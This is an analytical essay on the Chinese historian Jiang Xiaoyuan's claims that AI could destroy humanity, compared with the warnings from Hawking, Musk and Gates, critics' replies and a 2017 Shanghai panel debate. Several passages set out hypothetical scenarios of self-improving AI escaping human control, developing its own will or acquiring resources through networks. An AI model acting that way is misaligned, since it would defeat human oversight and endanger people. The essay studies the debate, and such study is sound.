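# Jiang Xiaoyuan and the Western warnings about artificial intelligence from Hawking, Musk and Gates

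## What did Hawking, Musk and Gates say, and who is Jiang Xiaoyuan?

Jiang Xiaoyuan (江晓原) is a Chinese historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who has publicly argued since at least 2015 that artificial intelligence (AI) may destroy humanity. Shortly before, the entrepreneur Elon Musk (August 2014), the physicist Stephen Hawking (December 2014) and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates (January 2015) had voiced fears about AI. Each said only a few sentences. Jiang has cited such warnings to support his own argument.

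Much of Jiang's scholarly work is about the history of science rather than computers. IsisCB, a bibliography of the history of science, lists 54 entries under his name, including *Chinese Astrology and Astronomy* (2021), volumes of a general history of science and technology in China, and a chapter with Xu Zelin on how mathematicians in ancient China summed series. He also wrote a history of the Purple Mountain Observatory with Wu Yan. Wu Hui, then a doctoral student in history of science at Jiang's university, reviewed it in *拉着滚动条读历史* (吴, 2004). Jiang also writes about science fiction.

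By July 2017 Jiang headed the university's Institute for the History and Culture of Science. That month he sat on a public panel in Shanghai with a computer scientist, a neuroscientist and a sociologist, before about 300 listeners. The Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (Wenhui Bao, 2017), in *人工智能*, described the evening as a fierce debate between humanities scholars and natural scientists, and counted Jiang among the humanities scholars. He accepted the label "technological pessimist", meaning someone who expects some technologies to do more harm than good, and mentioned a new book whose title translates roughly as *What Should We Have Science Do Today?* Jiang thus came to AI as a historian and critic of science and, like the Westerners he cites, did not build AI systems for a living.

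### The terms of the debate

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future. A pandemic that kills a tenth of the population is a catastrophe but not an existential one, because the survivors can rebuild. Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. People who call AI an existential risk usually have superintelligence in mind, but someone can believe that superintelligence is possible and harmless, or that quite stupid machines could end civilisation.

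Chinese discussions, including Jiang's, rely heavily on a distinction between weak AI, which handles particular tasks, and strong AI, which matches human intelligence in general. In *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点*, Zhu Yehua (祝, 2017) quotes a 2016 interview in which Deng Zhidong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, used the terms this way. AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Deng considered it a revolution within weak AI.

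Philosophers use "strong AI" for a different claim, that a suitable program would have a mind, with understanding and consciousness. Readers who move between English and Chinese texts need to distinguish the two meanings because, on some views, a machine could outperform people at everything without understanding anything.

Yang Qingfeng (杨, 2025), a philosopher of technology at Fudan University, doubts in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* that AI develops continuously from narrow AI to general AI to superintelligence, as is commonly supposed. Yang compares AI's development to a rock with cracks that have not quite split it, and places one of the cracks where AI stops being a tool and becomes an agent.

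### The three warnings

Musk spoke first, in two Twitter messages on 3 August 2014, which Pasick (2014) reproduced in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*. In one, he recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and added: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In the other, he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", an outcome he called "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system.

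Musk gave no argument in the tweets and in effect relied on Bostrom's book for one, so a follower who did not read it would learn only that a rich and technically informed man was worried. He gave no date, and did not say what sort of machine he feared or what being careful would involve. He was somewhat more specific in October, when, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*, he said that governments should begin regulating AI development, and that HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" beside what was possible. He also gave $10 million for research on making AI safe, which is hard to reconcile with a picture of him as an enemy of the technology.

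Hawking's warning came on 2 December 2014, in reply to a BBC interviewer's question about his new speech software, which learned how he thought and suggested the words he might want next. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes him as saying, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." By "full" he meant a machine able to match or surpass people. He said such a machine would "take off on its own" and improve its own design faster and faster, while humans, "limited by slow biological evolution", could not compete and "would be superseded".

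Unlike the tweets, Hawking's statement to the BBC gives an argument, though a brief one. A machine that improves its own design gets better at improving it, so its progress speeds up. Human brains change over many thousands of years, so the machine pulls ahead and stays ahead. If these premises hold, humans would lose their place as the most capable beings on Earth, but they would not necessarily die out. Chimpanzees have long been less capable than humans and still exist. To get from "superseded" to "the end of the human race", Hawking needed a reason why the machine would harm people or take what they need, and he did not give the BBC one.

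In the interview that included his famous warning, Hawking also called the primitive forms of AI built so far very useful. The BBC's video report, *Stephen Hawking*, mentions his view that new technology brought many benefits as well as some risks. He gave his most balanced assessment in Beijing in 2017, when he said that powerful AI would be "either the best thing, or the worst, ever to happen to humanity", and that nobody yet knew which.

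Gates gave his view on 28 January 2015 in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, where a user had asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be and whether encrypting all internet traffic might protect people from it. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* quotes his full reply, which does not address encryption. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," he wrote. He expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, which should be positive "if we manage it well". A few decades later, "the intelligence is strong enough to be a concern". He agreed with Musk "and some others", and did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

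This is the mildest of the three statements. Gates never mentioned extinction, although the question had invited him to, and he described a sequence of events without giving a mechanism. He was optimistic about the near term. Design News (2015) reported that in the same session he predicted that within ten years computers would be very good at vision, speech and translation, and that robots would pick fruit and move hospital patients.

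Gates's answer did not name Hawking either. Journalists grouped the three men together, Quartz in its headline and others in the same week. When Gates returned to the subject on Reddit in 2016, Hutt (2016) covered it in *Bill Gates on Reddit*, under a headline that had Gates agreeing with both Hawking and Musk. The grouping reflects their shared worry reasonably well but obscures how much their statements differed. Hawking spoke outright of the end of the human race, Musk compared AI with a weapon, and Gates expressed concern about something several decades off.

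### Objections from people who worked on AI

Others disagreed with the warnings from the start. The BBC story that reported Hawking's warning also quoted Rollo Carpenter, who created the conversation program Cleverbot, as saying that humans would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". Carpenter expected full AI within a few decades and granted that it might conceivably destroy us, but he was betting that it would not. Only days before Gates wrote his answer, the senior Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz had said that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI posed any great risk, as The Week's *Bill Gates* noted.

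Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) contrasted the three men's warnings with the views of machine learning specialists. Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, said superintelligence would not appear suddenly or by accident. Musk had invested in Vicarious to keep an eye on the field, but the magazine found that the company was doing no work on superintelligence. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, distinguished intelligence from autonomy, saying that a system can be very capable without having aims of its own. He was gentler on Musk than the magazine was, and called Musk's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted".

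The roboticist Alan Winfield had objected in 2014 that disaster would require five conditions to hold: humans build an AI equal to themselves, it comes to understand fully how it works, it succeeds in improving itself, it starts to consume resources, and people fail to switch it off. Michael Shermer quoted him in his column for Scientific American, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017). The probability of all five is the product of their probabilities, each taken given the ones before. If each were one in two, the result would be one in thirty-two, which is still not a small chance of extinction. The arithmetic is right, but it settles little, because the individual probabilities may be high. Someone who thinks that an AI equal to human engineers could very probably improve itself, and that a machine cleverer than its operators would be hard to switch off, will multiply numbers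 close to one.

*Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a reply to Hawking by an AI expert on the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, attacks his premise instead. It argues that computers can never reproduce the whole human mind because they lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight. The argument about understanding comes from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a program that answers questions about Chinese stories correctly without understanding a word of them. Yet the reply partly agrees with Hawking, since it accepts that badly designed autonomous weapons could together set off a catastrophe while remaining stupid. Hawking's warning requires only a machine that can redesign itself better than people can, and it is not obvious that such a machine would need to be conscious.

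Several of these critics based their objections on how limited AI still was. One researcher in the Popular Science article thought even the intelligence of a mouse was far off, and Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars before anyone had landed there. It was reasonable in 2015 to object that advanced AI was far off, but that objection is much weaker now. LeCun's point about autonomy has not weakened in the same way.

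### How the warnings reached China

Chinese readers met the warnings largely through the press, and often in a blunter form. After AlphaGo's victory, Liu Zhiyuan (刘, 2016) relayed Hawking's sentence from the BBC in *人工智能时代来临，拥抱还是拒绝？*, a book review in the magazine *Science and Technology Review* (科技导报). Hawking had said "the development of full artificial intelligence", but Liu wrote 人工智能的全面发展, "the full development of artificial intelligence". This shifted the danger from one kind of machine that did not yet exist to the all-round progress of the whole field, which was already happening.

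A year later, in the same magazine, Zhu described Hawking and Musk as "firmly" opposed to AI's development. Zhu's evidence does not support this. It consists of an article by Hawking on job losses and a July 2017 speech in which Musk asked American state governors for government oversight.

Hawking opened the Global Mobile Internet Conference in Beijing by video in late April 2017. *Stephen Hawking's question to China* (Meng, 2017) describes the conference as a major annual event with thousands of people from the technology industry. The online science outlet 知识分子 (2017) published the speech in English and Chinese in *霍金最新演讲*.

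This statement is much fuller than the one to the BBC. Hawking argued that a computer can in principle achieve anything a biological brain can, so computers can in theory exceed human intelligence. He added the step missing from his 2014 argument, that AI "could develop a will of its own" in conflict with ours. He judged the existing tools for controlling AI inadequate and asked for more research on control. He pointed to an open letter on AI research that he and Musk had signed in January 2015, and said it was meant to be "informative, but not alarmist". His remarks on whether AI would help, ignore or destroy us repeat almost exactly what his critic Carpenter said in 2014. So does the optimistic view about which Hawking said he was "not so sure".

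The Chinese version again makes some of Hawking's statements stronger. He said that humanity might be "conceivably destroyed" by AI, but the translator wrote 很可能, "very likely". He suggested that research should aim "not only" to make AI more capable but also to benefit society, which the translator changed to a shift from the first aim to the second. "Full AI" was again translated as the all-round development of AI.

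Chinese executives, scientists and internet users then asked questions, mostly about other subjects. Kai-Fu Lee, the investor, asked how to restrain large internet companies that hold huge stores of personal data. The singer and investor Hu Haiquan did ask about extinction, and whether humanity faced any insoluble danger of its own making. Hawking listed overpopulation, disease, war, famine, climate change and water shortages, but not AI.

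In August 2019, Musk debated Jack Ma, co-founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, for 45 minutes in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Ma argued that people cannot create something cleverer than themselves, then conceded that computers may be smarter but said that wisdom comes from experience and stays with humans. Losing to a machine at Go troubled him no more than losing a race to a car. Musk answered that AI researchers' biggest mistake was failing to imagine anything more intelligent than themselves. He said that a computer would find talking with a human like talking to a tree. He proposed that humans join the machines through brain implants from his company Neuralink.

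ITPro's *Ma and Musk trade clashing view in AI threat* reports that Musk also repeated his 2014 description of humanity as a "biological boot loader" and spoke of human civilisation giving way to a superior kind of life. The Chinese version was milder in this case. 文汇报's *人工智能来了，人类应该怎么办？* prints a long Chinese text of the debate, taken from a book by the conference's organisers, which does not include that passage. It keeps Musk's remark that civilisation might perish through an outside force or its own error, but there he is arguing for settling other planets.

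Warnings about AI still appear in the Chinese press. In July 2025, *China Daily* published *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?* by the AI researcher Toby Walsh. The article opens with warnings from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Unlike Hawking, Altman runs a company that builds AI, and Walsh notes that Altman profits when people think the technology is powerful.

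## How did Jiang cite and interpret the Western warnings?

Jiang's 2015 remarks come from a newspaper feature by Liu Liyuan (刘, 2015), who did most of the citing rather than Jiang. *Wenhui Bao* published it on 17 April under a headline about whether AI was humanity's "Terminator". Later that year, *Science and Technology Review* reprinted it in a special issue for the World Robot Conference as *智能机器人会超越人类吗* ("Will intelligent robots surpass humans?"). Liu quotes Jiang, the engineer Li Jie of the University of Cincinnati, and Chen Zifu, a doctoral student in the history of science at Jiang's university who had a background in computing.

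Liu, not Jiang, introduces the Westerners who forecast AI's future. The article opens with Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who expects computers to surpass people by 2045 and looks forward to it. It mentions Hawking next and, near the end, James Barrat, whom Liu calls an AI expert. Barrat is a documentary maker, according to Scientific American's *Our Final Invention*. The article does not mention Musk or Gates, although both had spoken about AI within the previous nine months. Jiang's own Western material is nearly all fiction: the films *Lucy* and *Eagle Eye*, the television series *Person of Interest*, Isaac Asimov's robots, and short stories from the journal *Nature*.

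A Chinese newspaper had reported a milder version of Hawking's warning before the BBC interview. In June 2014, 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily, 2014) reported in *机器人"进化"卡在哪？* that he had said on an American comedy programme that AI might become a real danger in the not too distant future.

Liu's paraphrase of the later BBC warning is close to the original. It keeps the condition that people must first build a machine equal to themselves, though it softens "would be superseded" to "may eventually be surpassed". But Liu explains the warning by machines' ability to upgrade themselves, and gives the everyday example of an email program that learns which messages its user treats as junk. Hawking was talking about a machine that redesigns itself, whereas a junk filter adjusts numbers inside a program that people designed. Readers of Liu's article could easily think that email programs had already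 begun to redesign themselves.

Jiang was more careful on this point. He told Liu about a board-game program on his computer that studied strong players' games online until he could hardly beat it. Then he found a Ming dynasty move that was missing from the online database, and his winning rate rose from under 20% to 70%. A programmer could fix the weakness by adding a rule that makes the program learn from any opponent who keeps beating it. Jiang would be frightened if a program came up with such a rule by itself, but he admitted that there was hardly any evidence of this yet. Such a program is much closer to Hawking's worry than a junk filter is, though Jiang did not mention Hawking.

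### Two years and thirty years

Jiang said that moving from weak to strong AI might take several decades. He said everyone agreed that the next step, from strong AI to superintelligence, would be very fast. Some people predicted it would take two years, he said, and the longest prediction was 30 years. He named no source for any of these claims.

The two numbers match results from a survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people, most of them AI researchers, and 170 answered. In one question, they asked respondents to assume that machines could already do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years of that point. The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for 30 years.

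Müller and Bostrom wrote the intervals of two and 30 years into the question. Respondents did not have to offer either as a forecast, and they could not answer "50 years", because the question did not ask for a date. The median respondent thought a two-year transition unlikely and left a one-in-four chance that it would take more than 30 years or never happen. Among the 29 respondents from a list of the most cited AI authors, the median probability of a transition within 30 years was only 50%. If Jiang's numbers come from this survey, his account presents an unlikely case as a prediction and the survey's longest interval as the longest time anyone expects.

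Jiang's use of the survey is a conjecture. Bostrom included the results in *Superintelligence*, the book Musk had recommended, so anyone following the debate in early 2015 could have seen them. The pair of numbers is unusual enough to make coincidence unlikely. But Jiang may have got them at second or third hand, and somebody else may have turned the intervals into forecasts before he saw them.

The change matters because the speed of the transition determines how much time people would have to notice trouble and respond. Jiang said that if AI escaped control, it would begin to do so at the strong stage and finish at the super stage. Because he gave 30 years as the maximum, his audience never hears of the slow case, which is the least alarming. Not everyone in the same article agreed. Li Jie says that software does not think for itself and improves only within the field people set for it.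 Chen says that even the most optimistic computer scientists expected AI to match a single person's intellect only some time this century, without the emotions or the will.

Jiang illustrated the passage from strong AI to superintelligence with *Lucy*, a 2014 film in which a drug gives a young woman ever greater use of her brain. He granted that the film is a fantasy about human brains, but called Lucy's development a diagram of that passage, because her knowledge expands rapidly once she crosses a boundary. The film illustrates sudden growth well enough, but it leaves out the essential part of Hawking's argument, which is that a machine's progress would speed up because each improvement helps it make the next. Lucy's abilities grow because of a drug, so someone who doubted that a real machine would behave like this would find no reason in the film to change their mind.

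### The stories in *Nature*

In 2015 Jiang and his colleague Mu Yunqiu had just finished translating an anthology of science fiction from *Nature*, the British scientific journal, which prints very short stories alongside its research. About ten of the stories dealt with AI. Liu reports that most of these end absurdly and that they share a sense of unease. Jiang explained that Western science fiction writers and researchers seemed to have an unwritten rule that fiction should question research and imagine the bad futures it might bring. He added that the writers published in *Nature* were well regarded and followed the current trend. Liu concluded that fears about AI were apparently not groundless.

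Liu's conclusion does not follow from Jiang's premise. Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were false. Writers who make it a rule to imagine bad futures will write gloomy stories about AI whether or not AI is dangerous. The stories may still be useful, since they can describe a danger that researchers have overlooked, but researchers need other evidence to establish whether that danger is real.

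Publication in *Nature* may also give the stories more weight than they deserve. Jiang himself later attacked the journal's prestige in a lecture that 文汇报 printed in February 2017. He said that he and Mu had come upon the subject while studying the journal's science fiction. He objected that *Nature* has no editorial board, that its editors alone decide what to publish, and that only three of its 18 or so sections contain academic papers. By his account, publication in *Nature* does not guarantee the quality of research, let alone of a story.

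Xu Yingjin (徐, 2022), a philosopher at Fudan University, takes a much less favourable view of science fiction in *阐释的偏差*, an article on how films and television misrepresent AI. A film about AI has to work as drama and is also supposed to explain some science, but no audience will sit through five minutes on convolutional neural networks. Film-makers therefore drop the science and make the machine a character, and viewers readily credit it with a mind, much as children talk to dolls. Xu says this leads to three errors: that AI normally looks human, that it can see and know everything and so oppress people, and that it easily learns to converse and feel. These errors spread into the news. Saudi Arabia made the humanoid robot Sophia a citizen in 2017, although on Xu's account Sophia was just speech recognition, a chat program and a synthetic voice in a lifelike body.

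Xu does not mention Jiang or the *Nature* stories, and Jiang avoids the first error. He told Liu that Asimov's robots were limited by their size, because a body can hold only so much computing hardware, but that the internet removes this limit. He said a machine on the network would need no body, since it could use thousands of computers and order parts for whatever it wanted to build. Jiang took this idea from *Eagle Eye* and *Person of Interest*, so films had at least not taught him to look for danger only in humanoid robots.

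Xu's second objection applies to him more directly. Xu argues that great computing power does not make a machine all-knowing, because the machine depends on knowledge that people have gathered and organised, and so cannot exceed the present limit of human wisdom. This is true of the all-knowing computers in films, but the argument is too broad. Xu describes how AlphaGo improved by playing tens of thousands of games against itself, and the program went on to beat the best human players. A machine could also do great damage with incomplete or wrong knowledge.

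The third objection now looks weak. Xu thought it very hard, with existing technology, to build a program that could chat as freely as the one in the film *Her*, but ChatGPT appeared three months after the article. Here the films gave the public a better idea of what was coming than Xu did, although they didn't explain how it would work.

Jiang had once applied a stricter test to fiction. In *善可有恶果，恶可有善因*, Jiang (江, 2012) reviewed a novel by Wang Jinkang about an alien who watches over humanity, and compared it with Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*. Jiang wrote that Liu had invented his scenes of a universe without morality and set them in extreme conditions of his own making, whereas he considered Wang's picture of early humans killing and eating one another an accurate distillation of history, which readers therefore could not dismiss. The history may be less certain than Jiang suggests,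 but the distinction is a good one, and *Lucy* falls on the invented side.

### Where Jiang names Hawking and Einstein

The one passage known so far in which Jiang names Hawking is about science and philosophy, not AI. At a public panel in Shanghai in July 2017, the neuroscientist Lin Longnian said that philosophy withdraws from each field that science reaches. According to 文汇报 (2017), Jiang replied that Hawking in his later years had instead handed many fields back to the philosophers. Jiang said that in *The Grand Design* (2010), written with the physicist Leonard Mlodinow, Hawking had found that science may not deliver truth. He added that people have had many pictures of the external world, and that all of them are equally reasonable philosophically.

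This is half of what the book contains. Hawking and Mlodinow argue that people know reality only through models, and that when two models fit the observations equally well, neither is more real than the other. Jiang left out the condition about observations, without which a flat Earth would be as good a picture as a round one. Hawking and Mlodinow also write on the first page that "philosophy is dead", so they are not returning territory to philosophers. Jiang had to pass over that sentence, the best known in the book, to find in Hawking an ally for the humanities. Wu Yumei and Sun Xiaochun put the phrase, with a question mark, in the title of their paper on Hawking's philosophy, *哲学已死?*. *宏大設計抑或是巨大迷思*, a critique from Hong Kong Baptist University, interprets the book as claiming that science can fully answer the ultimate questions of existence.

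Jiang used Einstein's example to answer another of Lin's points, that other countries would develop AI if China did not. Einstein had promoted the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, by warning President Roosevelt that Nazi Germany was working on one. In the discussion that 文汇报 printed, Jiang said that Einstein, late in life, signed a declaration demanding a ban on nuclear weapons because he had recognised that the bomb was evil in itself, though there had been no choice at the time. Jiang's outline is correct. Einstein signed the 1939 letter to Roosevelt, which Leo Szilard had largely drafted, but did not work on the bomb. The 1955 declaration, which Bertrand Russell drafted, went further than Jiang suggested, since it asked governments to give up war and stated that renouncing nuclear weapons would not be enough.

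Musk had also compared AI with nuclear weapons, but only to convey how dangerous it might be. Jiang was interested in why people build a weapon they fear. Jiang's comparison concerns what Einstein and his rivals did, so it does not depend on Einstein's fame, and anyone can check whether countries developing AI are in a similar position.

No known text by Jiang names Musk or Gates, though he has published a great deal and one may exist. He did reject the idea of merging humans with machines, which Musk later put to Jack Ma in Shanghai. When a member of the 2017 audience suggested that humans and machines might evolve together, Jiang answered that a mind joined to a machine could be manipulated. He said that if somebody could implant memories, people might no longer know who they were, and merging might then be only a gentle way of exterminating humanity. Jiang shares Musk's fear of superintelligence,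 but he sees merging, which Musk offers as protection, as another form of the danger.

Jiang writes about extraterrestrial life in fiction, so Hawking's warning about aliens seems an obvious one for him to discuss. In 2010 Hawking said that a more advanced civilisation would probably destroy humanity. Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, compared this with the warning about AI and observed that the two, if taken seriously, could imply that people should neither look for advanced aliens nor try to build superior machines. Jiang's review of Wang's novel discusses why aliens have never appeared but does not mention Hawking, and no comment by Jiang on the warning has been found elsewhere. It remains to be checked whether he responded to the open letter of March 2023, in which Musk and many others asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems.

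### What a famous name can support

As a physicist, Hawking was well placed to judge whether any law of nature prevents a machine from outperforming a brain, and he thought none did. Gates knew the software industry, and Musk had invested in AI companies. Their experience is a good reason to take the subject seriously, but it gives none of them special insight into how soon superintelligence might arrive or whether it would harm people, so their fame adds little to their arguments on those questions.

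The warnings from Hawking, Musk and Gates were also not three independent judgments. Musk referred his followers to Bostrom's book, and Gates said he agreed with Musk. If Bostrom's argument has a flaw, Musk's support does not fix it, and Gates's agreement with Musk does not show that Gates checked the argument himself.

Fame reliably brings attention. In December 2014, *The Future Threat of AI (2014)* remarked that Hawking's and Musk's names would provide "a media distraction for a day or two". Fame also makes people reluctant to object. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, written by an AI specialist, began by noting how rarely one has to declare "a much-loved genius" wrong. 知识分子 introduced Hawking's Beijing speech as the work of the wisest mind in the world.

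At the Shanghai event, the computer scientist Wei Hui said Hawking had predicted that machines would take over half of humanity's 750 occupations within 20 years. Wei doubted that it would happen so soon. The numbers look more like those in a 2013 study by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who examined 702 occupations and judged 47% of American jobs to be at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. If they come from that study, Wei was doubting Frey and Osborne's forecast, not Hawking's.

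Rejecting the warnings because the three men were not specialists would be just as bad an argument. The soundness of Hawking's reasoning about self-improvement does not depend on who puts it forward. As a historian, Jiang relies on this principle more than Hawking did.

Jiang also values authorities who can be held responsible for their mistakes. In his lecture on *Nature*, he recalled a time when a leading Chinese scholar could appoint colleagues on his own judgement. Jiang said the system looked arbitrary, but everyone knew whom to blame for a bad appointment, whereas nobody answers for a decision made by counting citations. Hawking put his famous name to the warning he gave the BBC, but he set no date for it, so it could never be proved wrong.

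## What did Jiang add, and how did Chinese scientists reply?

Jiang made his most detailed known case against AI on 8 July 2017, at the Shanghai panel where he also spoke about Einstein and Hawking's philosophy. Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University, opened the evening with a lecture on AI in the twenty years since the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. He and Jiang then held a discussion with the brain scientist Lin Longnian of East China Normal University and the Fudan sociologist Yu Hai, who chaired. In the discussion, as 文汇报 printed it on 18 July, no one mentions Hawking, Musk or Gates. 文汇报 (2017) printed the lecture and the audience's questions the next day, and Jiang doesn't use Hawking there either to support the claim that AI is dangerous.

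### From lost jobs to extinction

Yu raised the subject of danger by recalling Jiang's remark that humanity is playing with two very dangerous fires, biotechnology and AI. Jiang had said nearly the same in 文汇报 in April 2015. This time he began with unemployment. He said AI experts typically answer public worries about it by saying that new technology removes old jobs but creates new ones. Yet the same experts, he noted, also say that AI will be able to take over more than 90% of jobs, and he asked whether that 90% included the new ones. He added that mass unemployment must make society irreversibly unstable, and that this might even end with AI destroying humanity.

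Only the question about the 90% is an argument. Jiang did not say which experts he meant, and a forecast about 90% of jobs presumably covers only the jobs that exist today, not new ones. But his objection still holds. If AI can do 90% of today's jobs because it is good at most kinds of work, it will probably be good at most new kinds too. If machines take 90 of an economy's 100 jobs and can also do nine in ten new jobs, it takes 900 new jobs to re-employ those 90 people. Anyone who makes both claims needs to explain why the new jobs would suit people better than the old ones did.

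Two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation offered something like a reason two days after the panel, in interviews with *People's Daily* that Zhu summarises. Neither was replying to Jiang. Wang Feiyue said that where AI was truly in use, workers had changed roles rather than lost their jobs, because people still had to monitor the system, analyse information and guide the process. Yi Jianqiang expected some shock to employment but thought that work would take new forms rather than vanish. Wang limited his claim to "the present stage", and a more capable system could probably take over much of the monitoring too.

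Si Lu, a member of the Shanghai audience and a personnel manager at a maker of electrical equipment, gave an example that supports both sides. Si said that robot arms had reduced the staff of one workshop at the company's solar panel factory in Hangzhou from more than 300 to 80. The company now wanted workers who could program, read equipment data and adjust the process. Those who stayed had changed roles, much as Wang described, but most of the workshop's jobs were gone. Si did not say what happened to the other workers, who may have found jobs elsewhere, and one workshop doesn't show what happens across a whole economy.

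Jiang next argued that unemployment would lead to instability. In the debate he only asserted this, but when he answered Si he explained how it could happen. He said that people without work could use their unlimited time to accumulate grievances, though some people expect them to live more comfortably or do creative things. He doubted that existing institutions and morals could cope with a society in which most people did not work. That worry is reasonable, but he presented it to Si as a possibility, whereas in the debate he had said that instability must follow. He also did not discuss whether the unemployed would have an income, which would surely affect how angry they became, or why a society could not recover.

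Jiang gave no argument for the final step, from an unstable society to AI destroying humanity. A society in turmoil might even lose the ability to build advanced machines. In 2015 he had described a different route to disaster, in which AI escapes human control, which could happen without anyone losing a job. His 2017 argument conflates the two routes. Kai-Fu Lee, in the June 2017 *New York Times* column that opens Zhu's article, worried about the economic effects of AI but not about it escaping human control. Lee regarded AI as a tool and not a form of intelligence, but still expected it to redefine work, cause unprecedented economic imbalance and perhaps shift power between countries.

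Jiang's one piece of practical advice depends only on the economic part. He said that China led the world in using industrial robots, and that encouraging them before society was ready would cause trouble later. Local governments could consider supporting robots that improved the technology of production. But if a factory wanted robots merely to cut costs, the government should not encourage it, let alone adopt policies that favour it, because the losses might outweigh the gains. This is much milder than a ban, since a factory could still buy the robots with its own money.

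The distinction is hard to apply, though, because the same machine often does both. Wei pointed out a third motive in his reply to Si. Many factories run short of labour every year around the Spring Festival, when migrant workers go home, and factories in Zhejiang province were eager to automate for that reason. Wei called the lost jobs a pain that Chinese industry would have to bear as it changed.

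### Stopping at the source

After Jiang mentioned the destruction of humanity, Yu said this would violate the highest principle, existence itself, and quoted the *Book of Changes*, which calls giving life the great virtue of heaven and earth. Lin was less alarmed, and saw a 50% chance that humans would wipe out the machines and a 50% chance that the machines would wipe out humans. Lin gave no basis for these odds and may not have meant them very seriously, but Jiang asked why, in that case, anybody should develop such machines. He said that people used to think of science and technology as boundlessly good, but now had to consider the danger too, and therefore had to stop some technologies at the source.

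Jiang meant this as a decision made before a technology matures, rather than rules for using it afterwards. He did not say who would make the decision or how they would enforce it.

Lin replied that if China gave up AI, American and British scientists would continue and even speed up. A country that stopped developing its science, Lin said, would end up where China was a century ago, backward and therefore beaten, or would be wiped out. This was the most serious objection anyone raised that evening, because a country that stops alone gives up the benefits of the technology while the danger remains.

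It fits badly, however, with Lin's own estimate of an even chance of extinction, which is far worse than the defeats China survived a century ago. Lin could reply that China would face the same odds if others built the machines. That would be true if China's work made little difference, but Wei had just told the audience that Chinese AI research was slightly behind America's and far ahead of every other country's. If Wei was right, a Chinese decision to stop would slow the field considerably, and an agreement between the Chinese and American governments would cover much of the world's research. Neither Jiang nor Lin discussed such an agreement.

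### The tiger

Jiang then brought up a slide on driverless cars, which said that nobody could assign guilt when one had an accident. He asked what Wei could do about this harm, since Wei recognized it. Wei answered that researchers still understood such harms poorly, so they would keep advancing the technology. Jiang asked whether Wei saw no problem with that, and Wei agreed that there was one.

Wei gave the example of a system for getting cars across junctions. A camera can confuse a traffic light with other red and green things in the street, so a designer might give every junction an internet address and have each car use its GPS position to look up the state of the light online. Anyone who hacked the site could then change the signal and cause a crash. Wei said the designer would try it anyway, because nobody had tried it before.

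Jiang thanked Wei for a vivid answer and brought up the Chinese idiom 养虎为患, to raise a tiger and so invite disaster. He said that when he had applied it to AI before, some people always trusted to luck and replied that the tiger was still small and a long way from eating anyone. He asked whether it would be more sensible to think through the dangers before deciding whether to raise a tiger. Wei replied that while a risk was small or still controllable, researchers thought more about whether something was challenging or feasible. This comes close to conceding Jiang's point, since it suggests that the people developing AI are not the ones thinking about its dangers.

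The comparison with a tiger cub assumes that AI will become dangerous, which Jiang needed to show. Tiger cubs are known to grow into animals that can kill people, but the panel disagreed about whether AI would become that dangerous. Wei's lecture gave reasons to think that AI was still very limited. A program from Chengdu had just scored 105 points in the mathematics paper of China's university entrance examination, and Wei explained that it lost marks because many questions were written in words instead of formulas. He said a computer would certainly break down if asked how many chickens and rabbits were in a cage with 10 heads and 30 legs. Wei thought that intelligence was like an iceberg, with nine-tenths under water, and listed forecasts that had failed, including Alan Turing's prediction that a program would pass his test by 2000.

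Language models now solve such word problems routinely (there are five of each animal), so Wei's measure of the tiger is out of date. In his 2015 interview in 文汇报, Jiang had made a better argument than the one about the tiger. He rejected the idea that a made thing can never surpass its maker, because no theorem proves it and clever children surpass their parents all the time. He also said that nobody can predict a breakthrough, so it might come soon. People might not recognise the danger when it first appeared, and by the time the signs were obvious it might be too late. If he is right, AI's weakness today is a poor guide to how long one can wait, though this does not mean that AI will be dangerous.

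Wei's hackable traffic lights, by contrast, are a danger people can learn from, because engineers would fix the flaw after the first crash. Jiang's case for deciding in advance is strongest for dangers that allow no second attempt, and it would have been more persuasive if he had said so.

Lin also defended scientists more generally, saying that science would always be double-edged but that the harm came from the people who used it, not from scientists. Fear of science did not help a nation survive, Lin said, and would not make society stand still. Lin had earlier drawn a parallel with animal research, saying it was evil by Jiang's standard because it killed animals, but that the resulting knowledge could help patients with brain diseases.

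The claim about users fits a tool that does nothing until somebody picks it up, but not a machine that acts by itself, as the machines in Lin's 50% case presumably would, because such a machine could do harm that no user wants. Wei's story is awkward for Lin even though it has a guilty user. The hacker causes the crash, but the designer knew about the weakness and built the system anyway. Researchers who experiment on laboratory animals know roughly what the harm will be and can stop if it is too great.

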